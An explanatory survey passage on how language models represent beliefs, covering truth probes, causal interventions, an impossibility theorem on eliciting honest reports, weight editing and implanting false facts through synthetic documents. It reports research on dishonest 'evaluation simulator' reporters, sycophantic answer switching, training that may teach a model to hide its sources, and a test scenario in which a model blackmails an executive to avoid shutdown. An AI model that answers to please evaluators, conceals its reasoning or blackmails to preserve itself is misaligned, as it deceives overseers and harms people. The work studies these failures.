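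A probe can score well without detecting truth. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that had scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Researchers can easily add negations to the training set, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, any statement that researchers can safely label as true is probably also widely accepted and easy to check online.

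Tests of uniformity have had mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. The researchers then collected cases of sycophancy, in which the model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer because a user who claimed expertise preferred it. The probes barely distinguished these switches from honest answers, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where, as with concordance, 0.5 is chance.

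When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, it worked well on all of them. This model therefore has a general truth direction, but researchers may miss it if they train on too narrow a set. That makes a new kind of lie hard to catch, because researchers will not have examples of it to train on. Some of the sycophancy cases may also not have been lies, since a user's claimed expertise might give a model reason to revise its belief.

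A probe can fail even when the model contains the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where one truth probe failed but another, trained on examples from more varied contexts, separated true from false perfectly.

The standard of use corresponds to the causal condition in Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis, while the other three concern whether people can read the representation reliably. A truth direction could meet those three and still have no more effect on the model's answers than a comment has on a Prolog program's output. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the activity along that direction and check whether the answers change.

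### Changing the activity to change the answer

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. For instance, they told a model that the capital of France was New York, then asked it what the capital of France was. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

To measure how strongly each city was present during the reasoning, the researchers copied the internal activity from each of many points into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. A city's score was the share of points at which it was mentioned. In Gemma-3-27B, the correct answer typically scored 0.45 higher than the false one when the question came alone. After the false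 claim, the false answer scored 0.35 higher. This gap was larger when the claim came from Encyclopedia Britannica (0.40) than from an anonymous Reddit post (0.22).

These scores could be a by-product of the reasoning with no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers looked for a point where the activity yielded only the answer the model was not going to choose. They reran the reasoning from there, adding this pattern to the activity at regular intervals and stopping before the final answer. They tested Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions and on pronoun puzzles like Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators. The balance between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random noise and unrelated patterns had no similar effect.

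This is good evidence that the patterns help cause the answer, with two qualifications. A case counted as a success if the preferred answer became relatively more probable, even when the model's final choice stayed the same. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. When they instructed the model to treat the user as absolutely authoritative, the false answer's lead grew to 0.49, but a model that was only complying might show the same pattern.

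*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy, using activity in the middle and last layers of Llama-3-8B. Putting false sentences before a statement made the model less likely to complete it correctly. When the researchers altered the part of this activity that separates true from false, the probability of the correct word tended to rise, with the false sentences still in place.

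In other experiments, probes could read directions that had little effect on the model's answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B produced a falsehood. A probe could tell true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction from the model's activity restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts, but removing a direction tied to the false word restored it in 11.

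Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B after instructing the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of simpler features. They ranked the features in two ways, by how much the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows the effect of removing features from the activity.

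| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features high on both lists | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| Features that only the probe relied on | 6% |
| Features chosen at random | 1% |

The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, 12% of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe's own. More importantly, in one test 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, so the model did not become more truthful. They take this as a sign that the features supply evidence for "True", but a feature that favoured the word "True" whatever the statement would produce much the same result.

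Ying and colleagues found a similar split between monitoring and control on about a thousand factual questions. Pushing the model's activity along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average. Pushing it along their general truth direction, which was best at detecting falsehoods across subjects, slightly lowered that ratio.

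Removing a direction may also leave an answer unchanged because the model can reach it another way, as in Clouseau's case. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. All these interventions last for only one response. To change what the model treats as true in later responses, developers have to alter its weights, for example by training it on a false fact.

### The weather reporter

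Developers might not need to decode a model's activity if they could train the model to report its beliefs honestly. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this aim "eliciting latent knowledge". "Latent" refers to facts that the questioners cannot observe themselves.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem precisely in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI weather reporter, which receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature against the measurements. They may also want to know whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The reporter can infer this from the measurements, perhaps better than the developers can.

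An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the reporter's own best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations)

where Pr stands for the reporter's own probabilities. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. This makes it tempting to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

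But developers can reward only answers they judge to be true. Suppose they judge whether it is sunny by temperature alone, and this gives the right answer on every training day. Training could then produce either of two reporters. The honest one gives its best guess about whether it is sunny, while the other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, gives the answer the developers would accept.

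| Day | Truth, which both reporters can infer | Evaluators' judgement | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm and dry | Sun | Sun | "Sun" | "Sun" |
| Training: cold and wet | No sun | No sun | "No sun" | "No sun" |
| Later: warm and wet | No sun | Sun | "No sun" | "Sun" |

The feedback contains no mistakes, but both reporters give the same answers on the training days, so both earn full reward. The proof generalizes this by comparing the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the evaluators' answer. While the evaluators are right, the same behaviour is best for both goals, so an agent that pursues either goal does as well as possible in training. A training method that may produce any agent that does this well may therefore produce the simulator. The only other condition is that the evaluators would go wrong in some situation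 outside the training. Training that depends only on behaviour and treats equally successful agents alike therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent.

If the evaluators had mistakenly marked warm, wet days as sunny during training, the honest reporter would have lost reward on those days. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. Checking answers carefully during training is therefore necessary but not enough.

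### Ways around the theorem

The theorem shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to reward, such as how easy they are to learn. An honest reporter might be easier to learn because it does not need to model the evaluators. But a language model has already been trained extensively to predict what people would say. Experiments would have to settle which tendency is stronger.

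*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of the evaluation during training and telling the model each time how good the evaluation is. Developers could then ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This may make honest answers more likely, but the theorem rules out a guarantee if the feedback still depends only on answers. Friedl and colleagues think their results also cover Scientist AI, a proposed system that would predict without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) replies that questions to such a system about facts could take a different form from questions about what people would say.

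Feedback could also depend on a model's internal activity. The theorem does not cover this kind of feedback, and Friedl and colleagues recommend investigating it. A truth probe could provide it, but would have a similar problem. People have to label the statements used to train the probe, so the labels fit "this is true" and "people would judge this to be true" equally well. Researchers would need other evidence, such as causal tests on questions that people tend to get wrong, to tell which one the probe had found. If developers then rewarded a model for satisfying the probe, training might change the activity that the probe measures without correcting the dishonest answers.

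The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about sunshine refers to something the agent represents. A learned system might instead predict the measurements from quantities that match no human word, and it is unclear what an honest answer about the sun would then be. Nobody chose the variables a trained network uses, whereas Cyc's staff chose the terms of its knowledge base and could at least look up how a term such as `UniversityStudent` connected to the rest.

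## Giving a language model a false fact

A developer who wants a language model to treat a claim as true in later conversations can state it in the prompt each time, edit chosen weights, or train the model on text that assumes it is true. Knowledge editing means changing a trained model so that it treats a chosen claim as true or false.

Most experiments use false facts because the model is unlikely to have learned them already, so if it starts giving the false answer, the edit is probably responsible. False beliefs also have uses in safety research. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, so researchers would like to give it the belief that the situation is real. They could also overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

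Suppose the false fact is that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). In a knowledge base, someone could make this change by editing the number in a single line, but a language model has no such line to edit.

### Weights as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed an influential method for editing weights directly. They studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, using facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which copies information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, a small network that transforms the activity at each token separately.

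The researchers used causal tracing to find out where the model retrieves a fact. They let the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its internal activity. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually made it stop predicting "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the saved activity at a single token and layer. If "Seattle" became more probable again, that activity carried something the model needed.

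The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that token.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these feed-forward parts work like a store of keys and values. The last step in each part multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a grid of weights, W, to give another list, v = Wk. The key k represents the subject, and the value v encodes what the model has learned about that subject. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes a new key-value pair into this store.

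To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds its key, k\*, by averaging the activity over 50 short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The last step replaces W with new weights Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is the gap between the new value and the layer's current value for k\*, scaled so that the new weights turn k\* into exactly v\*. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that the layer commonly receives and helps limit the disturbance to other stored pairs. The change is "rank-one" because it can shift the layer's output only in the direction of Λ, by an amount that depends on the incoming key.

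Suppose keys had only two numbers, C made no difference, and the Space Needle's key was (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) would keep its old value, but a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change, although nobody meant to edit it. Network A, the small network trained on sixteen sentences, had the same problem because its propositions shared weights.

In practice ROME kept this overlap fairly small. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false facts. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose old answer was still right, the model favoured that answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit and 40.4% after ordinary training on the false statement. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote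 that Curie had invented the first vaccine.

ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model can still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing that answer takes a second edit. Shakey needed only one general statement to get the reverse of every connection between rooms.

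### Editing in the wrong place

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer they tried except the last. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already recall. Causal tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change. The result is unexpected if ROME works by changing the weights that store a fact, because it should then work best at the layer where tracing locates that fact.

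At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, editing success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing result (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

A successful edit therefore does not prove that the edited weights held the old fact. In the second colour program, if a programmer adds `color(sky,blue).` above the line that makes the sky yellow, Prolog finds the new line first and prints "It's blue." But the old line remains, and a query for all yellow things still returns the sky. An edit to a network might likewise override a fact without removing it.

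### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and introduces a test with 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table lists the six checks, each made only after the edits it applied to.

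| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Carminowe's sibling. |
| Combination with facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. |
| Combination with facts about Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe. |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling. |
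| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. |
| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is the same person as before. |

Three editing methods, tried on five models, usually changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better. Edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors, perhaps because more connected facts had to change. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead gave the best results, though they were still far from perfect.

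*ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalization as the hardest of these tests and uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it. These explicit rules do part of what an inference engine does in a knowledge-based system.

Other researchers doubt that even the edited fact has really changed. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) put negation into the edit, the question, or both. Editing methods scored very high when the two matched, but the paper concludes that most of their success is illusory and comes from shortcuts. For example, a model that had only learned to produce "450" after "cake" would also produce it when asked which temperature was wrong. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about benchmarks that check the output only for particular prompts. They instead have the edited model assess claims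 itself, with other material in the prompt, as it might in ordinary use.

### What the model ought to conclude

These tests depend on somebody knowing what the model should treat as true after an edit, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and NASA called it rock. Developers would want to test edits to such basic beliefs, since a method that handled them could probably handle any edit, but they don't know which answers to count as correct.

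An edit also usually comes without a source or a reason. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London could ask who had said so, or whether someone had moved it. A model trained on many people's writing may also imitate different people in different contexts, and then it is unclear whose belief the edit is supposed to change.

Some of this also applies to explicit beliefs, since the school furniture program could give up the wrong assumption. But its designers wrote down how it should choose, and it recorded its choice. Hase and colleagues point out that predicting the next word in a fixed body of text does not obviously teach a network any procedure for revising beliefs, so there may be no such procedure for a few steps of further training to use.

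The researchers lacked right answers, so they built an artificial world that had them. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on simple sentences about people and things whose properties were statistically linked. For instance, where a person had studied made some occupations more likely than others. A separate calculation used the rules of probability to find the correct degree of belief in each statement after a new fact was introduced.

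In one case, changing where a person had studied should have made "politician" their most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer". The edited model gave the new place of study but did not update the occupation. When an edit should have changed the answer to a linked question about the same subject, the model gave the new answer 1% of the time. The edits hardly affected facts about other subjects. The model was so small that it had apparently not learned what "not" means, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

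### Forty thousand documents about cake

A much larger model did better with a different method. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give 24 false facts, usually one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They chose facts at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. |
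| An event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. |

For each fact, they began with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting reasons and likely consequences. They then compared three methods of getting the model to believe it.

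For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had another language model write 20 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and make them as convincing as it could. They used the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, treats weights as a store of keys and values. They split the description into single statements, such as one giving the best temperature for baking a cake, and replaced the answer in each.

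The third method, synthetic document finetuning, continues the model's original training with invented text. A language model generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, all written as if the fact were true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model to predict them all. The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model, excluding training.

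The researchers used the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact resembles one the model learned in its original training. To measure it, they examined the model's use of the fact, its response to challenges, and its internal activity.

To test whether the model used the false fact, they gave it tasks that involved the fact without mentioning it. For the cake, they asked for a program for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

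Prompting and document training both did well on these tasks, except that neither reliably made the model act on egregious false facts in practical work such as programming. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of the false fact without producing a coherent belief. Adding more edits for each statement did not consistently help.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would keep the false fact when challenged. They told it that someone had recently trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, citing details from the invented world.

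Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one response it wrote that 350°F was common advice, compared the two temperatures and settled on 450°F. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. This may only be because nobody had trained it to question its beliefs.

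Facts that contradicted basic knowledge held up much less well. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance used this rule to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticize a text that stated the rule, it identified the rule as false. Its belief depended on how someone asked, so an engineer who checked only the physics answers would have overestimated the change.

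### What the probes found

Behaviour alone could not show whether the model believed the false fact or only acted as if it did, so Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which they trained on general knowledge and applied to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the false fact as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

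In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts it already knew. For each fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 to tell true from false. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method was used to implant them. They missed the most plausible falsehoods implanted through documents: all the events dated after the original training data ended, and three of the five dated before.

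Detecting an implanted fact does not prove that the model disbelieved it. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could have made the implanted facts detectable.

Slocum and colleagues also found that the success of document training depended more on the variety of the documents than on their apparent authority. When they replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less in related tasks. Varied documents may lead the model to connect the fact to more of what it knows. They may also state more of the fact's consequences outright, in which case the language model that wrote them has done some of the reasoning. The tests can't fully separate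 these explanations.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could recognize such documents as false when asked. This should worry anyone who publishes false statements with a warning attached. The model failed to acquire the belief only when the training conversations explicitly told it to pretend.

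### One model for any false fact

Document training needs a new run for every set of facts, which is a problem for researchers who want to test a model under hundreds of different beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They marked off a section of the system prompt for facts and trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the fact each document was about in that section before the document. They hoped the model would learn to treat anything in that section as its own knowledge, including facts it had not been trained on.

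The belief rate is a behavioural measure, the share of responses in which the model acts on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. A response that begins "according to the provided facts" does not count, even if the rest of it fits the false fact.

On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training facts raised the rate by a roughly similar amount. In one example, the marked section contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model used this date, with 2023 as the current year, and answered 28.

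The same language model wrote the training facts and most of the test facts, which could have made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose, from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but it usually said it was following the marked section of the prompt. It acted on the fact without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

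The beliefs were also easier to overturn than those from documents about a single fact. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then claimed that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of these conversations, the newly trained model did so in 47%, and the models trained on a single fact did so more often still. Training can therefore make a statement in the prompt behave much more like learned knowledge, but has not made the two equivalent.

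### The Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to know whether the model was going along with a statement that it internally represented as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a method for translating a network's activity partway through its calculation into words. The lens approximates a Jacobian, which here is a table of how much each part of the final layer's activity changes when each part of a middle layer's activity changes slightly. Multiplying the middle layer's activity by this table estimates what that activity is pushing the model to write, and the model's own last step turns the estimate into a ranked list of words.

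The researchers counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", such as "wrong", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents. The table gives the average count across the middle layers, measured just after the model had read a fact in the marked section.

| Model | Fact it had just read | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
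| Trained on documents about one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the marked section | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the marked section | False | 0.013 |

The last model showed no more sign of rejecting a false fact than a true one. It may believe the false fact, or it may have learned not to check anything in the marked section. The lens can show that the words for doubt have disappeared but not why, so it can't settle which explanation is right. False statements elsewhere in the system prompt still produced a reading of 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models, well below the original model's 1.74 but far above the near-zero reading for the same statements in the marked section.

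### Training against the measure

The model still sometimes cited the prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without mentioning the marked section, even in its written reasoning. The share of conversations in which it stuck to the false fact when challenged rose from 47% to 55%, and on some other tests it matched models trained on a single fact.

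But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate. Before this stage, when the model didn't mention the prompt, that was a sign that it treated the fact as its own knowledge. Afterwards, it might only have learned not to mention the source. A model that treated the fact as its own knowledge and one that only hid the source would both earn the reward, as the two weather reporters did in training. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this makes their high belief rates harder to trust.

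Training did not reward the model for its lens readings, so they are better evidence than its statements. When challenged, the rewarded model tended to stand by facts with higher falsity readings less often (a correlation of −0.37). The lens therefore seems to have detected some doubt that the model no longer expressed. Rewarding low readings too would weaken this evidence in the same way.

The practical use that motivated the work has not yet succeeded. In a scenario where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers stated in the marked section that the situation was real. The larger model attempted blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with this statement and 13 of 120 without it, not a clear difference.

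### Compared with changing one line

The table compares the methods with editing a knowledge base that already contains a line about cake.

| Method | Cost of a new fact | Side effects | Consequences drawn | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a line | Very little, once someone has found the line | Changes to anything that depends on the line, wanted or not | Those the inference engine can derive in time | Change the line back |
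| Stating it in the prompt | A sentence or more in every conversation | Few outside the conversation | Many, but the model often gives the fact up when challenged | Delete the sentence |
| Editing chosen weights | A short calculation for each statement | Changes to subjects with similar keys | Few | Restore the old weights |
| Training on documents | $16 to $80 for the documents, plus a training run | Mentions of the fact where it doesn't belong, and a poorer sense of what is real | Many, except for facts that contradict basic knowledge | Restore the old weights |
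| Training the model to believe a marked section | One large training run, then a sentence per fact | A slightly poorer sense of what is real | Many, but the model holds them less firmly | Delete the sentence |

Document training can affect a model's answers on subjects far from the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that a drug called Relyvrio had done very well in trials, and it brought up the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The ordinary web texts reduced this tendency, as did a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, but neither removed it entirely.

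Sutradhar and Roger found that the training also made models more likely to believe in invented things that nobody had tried to teach them were real, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave such things a less than 1% probability of being real, on average. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave them 34%, and the model trained to believe the marked section gave them 12%.

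Restoring the old weights undoes an edit completely, but it also undoes everything else that developers have trained into the model since. If they had trained it on documents about cake and gravity together, they would have no simple way to remove only what it learned about cake. A truth maintenance program like Doyle's can withdraw or restore a single belief and its consequences.

A knowledge base, however, can infer only what its rules allow. Changing the line about cake would affect an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget only if someone had written rules connecting baking temperature to oven wear and oven wear to cost. Llama had learned enough about ovens and budgets from ordinary text to make that connection itself. But the developers have no list of the other connections it made, and can find them only by asking it more questions.

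## Language models that keep facts and notes outside their weights

Developers can keep some of a language model system's beliefs as readable statements in a separate store, so that changing them doesn't require editing the model's weights. A person could then correct the temperature for baking a cake by changing one line. MYCIN and Cyc applied their stored statements with an inference engine written by people, whereas the systems below rely at least partly on a trained network to apply theirs.

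### BeliefBank: correcting a model's answers

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built an early system of this type around Macaw, a question-answering language model. Macaw classified nearly all true statements about common animals and plants as true, but it also classified many false ones as true, including "A poodle is a bathroom." The researchers left Macaw's weights unchanged and recorded each answer in a store, the BeliefBank, as a sentence labeled true or false, with a number for Macaw's confidence.

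They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a dog and a bird. A constraint solver then searched for the set of true and false labels for the stored answers that had the lowest total penalty. Reversing one of Macaw's answers added a penalty based on Macaw's confidence, and breaking a rule added a penalty equal to the rule's weight.

Macaw classified a pine as a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence in these answers was 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose also that the rule "trees are plants" has a weight of 0.8 and the rule "nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate" has a weight of 1.

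| Choice | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | The pine is both a plant and a vertebrate (1) | 1.0 |
| Reject "a pine is a vertebrate" | One reversed answer (0.7) | 0.7 |
| Reject "a pine is a plant" | One reversed answer (0.9) and a tree that is not a plant (0.8) | 1.7 |
| Reject both "plant" and "tree" | Two reversed answers (0.9 and 0.9) | 1.8 |

The solver therefore changes the label of "a pine is a vertebrate" to false. The numbers here are invented, but the real system made this correction.

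The store also affected Macaw's answers to later questions. For each new question, the program chose up to three stored beliefs that would clash most with a possible answer and put them in front of the question. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the program put the stored belief "a swallow is not a fish" in front of the question.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a system accepts most true statements and few false ones. Macaw alone scored 69.3. Feeding stored beliefs back to it raised the score to 79.5, the solver alone raised it to 85.8, and the two together raised it to 86.6. The solver also raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the stored beliefs satisfy, from 72.5% to about 95%.

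Most of the improvement therefore came from the solver, a classical component that people can follow step by step. The test also favoured the solver, because the researchers labelled some statements by hand and worked out the rest using the same rules that the solver enforced. It would not have this advantage on ordinary questions.

In a brief further test, after the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the store, six on average. Final accuracy and consistency each rose two points more than the corrected beliefs alone accounted for, so the corrections had also improved other beliefs.

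The solver also made mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because several weak rules about things like tails and catching mice added up. An engineer could trace this error to particular rules and lower their weights. In another error, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog when the question followed the false belief "A poodle is not a mammal", though it had answered correctly without that reminder. This error is harder to trace because the store shows which false sentence Macaw received, but not how Macaw got from that sentence to its answer.

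### Training a model to look facts up

Macaw's weights still held everything it had learned, so they could contradict the store. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep many facts out of the weights from the start. They first described the design in 2025, under the name "large memory language models".

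They began by marking up the facts in a large collection of Wikipedia text. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did this for 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from those examples to do the rest. The marked text looks roughly like this:

`Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.`

The part in brackets is a lookup, and each lookup also became an entry in a database of 54.6 million facts. Ordinary training penalizes the model for every token it fails to predict, which pushes it to memorize dates. Zhao and colleagues removed that pressure by changing the quantity that training minimizes:

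L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. The number mₜ is 0 for tokens in the looked-up value and 1 for nearly all others, so the model gets no penalty for failing to predict the date inside the brackets. It is penalized for failing to predict the date after the brackets, but it can avoid this by copying the date from inside them. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right query and using the result, and much less for remembering the date.

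When the finished model writes about Napoleon, it produces a marker and the words "Napoleon, Birth Date". A program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value. The model then continues writing. The table compares models on three tests.

| Model | Facts in its biographies that a trusted source supports | Statements completed correctly | Questions about lesser-known subjects answered correctly |
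|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited memory model of the same size | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| The same model without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

With its database, the small model came close to a model about eighteen times its size on two of the tests and beat it on the third. Without the database, it still completed 38.5% of the statements. Some completions are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

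Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After they removed the entries for some of these authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never received those facts. Its performance on other subjects did not fall. Training an ordinary model to forget the same facts damaged some of its other abilities. They argue that correcting an entry should be just as simple, though the experiment covered only deletion.

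### Deleted facts that come back

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined what remains after a deletion. In 12,228 tests, they removed every recorded wording of a fact, then asked the model about it with lookups on and again with them off. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, so the weights were rarely the source of that answer.

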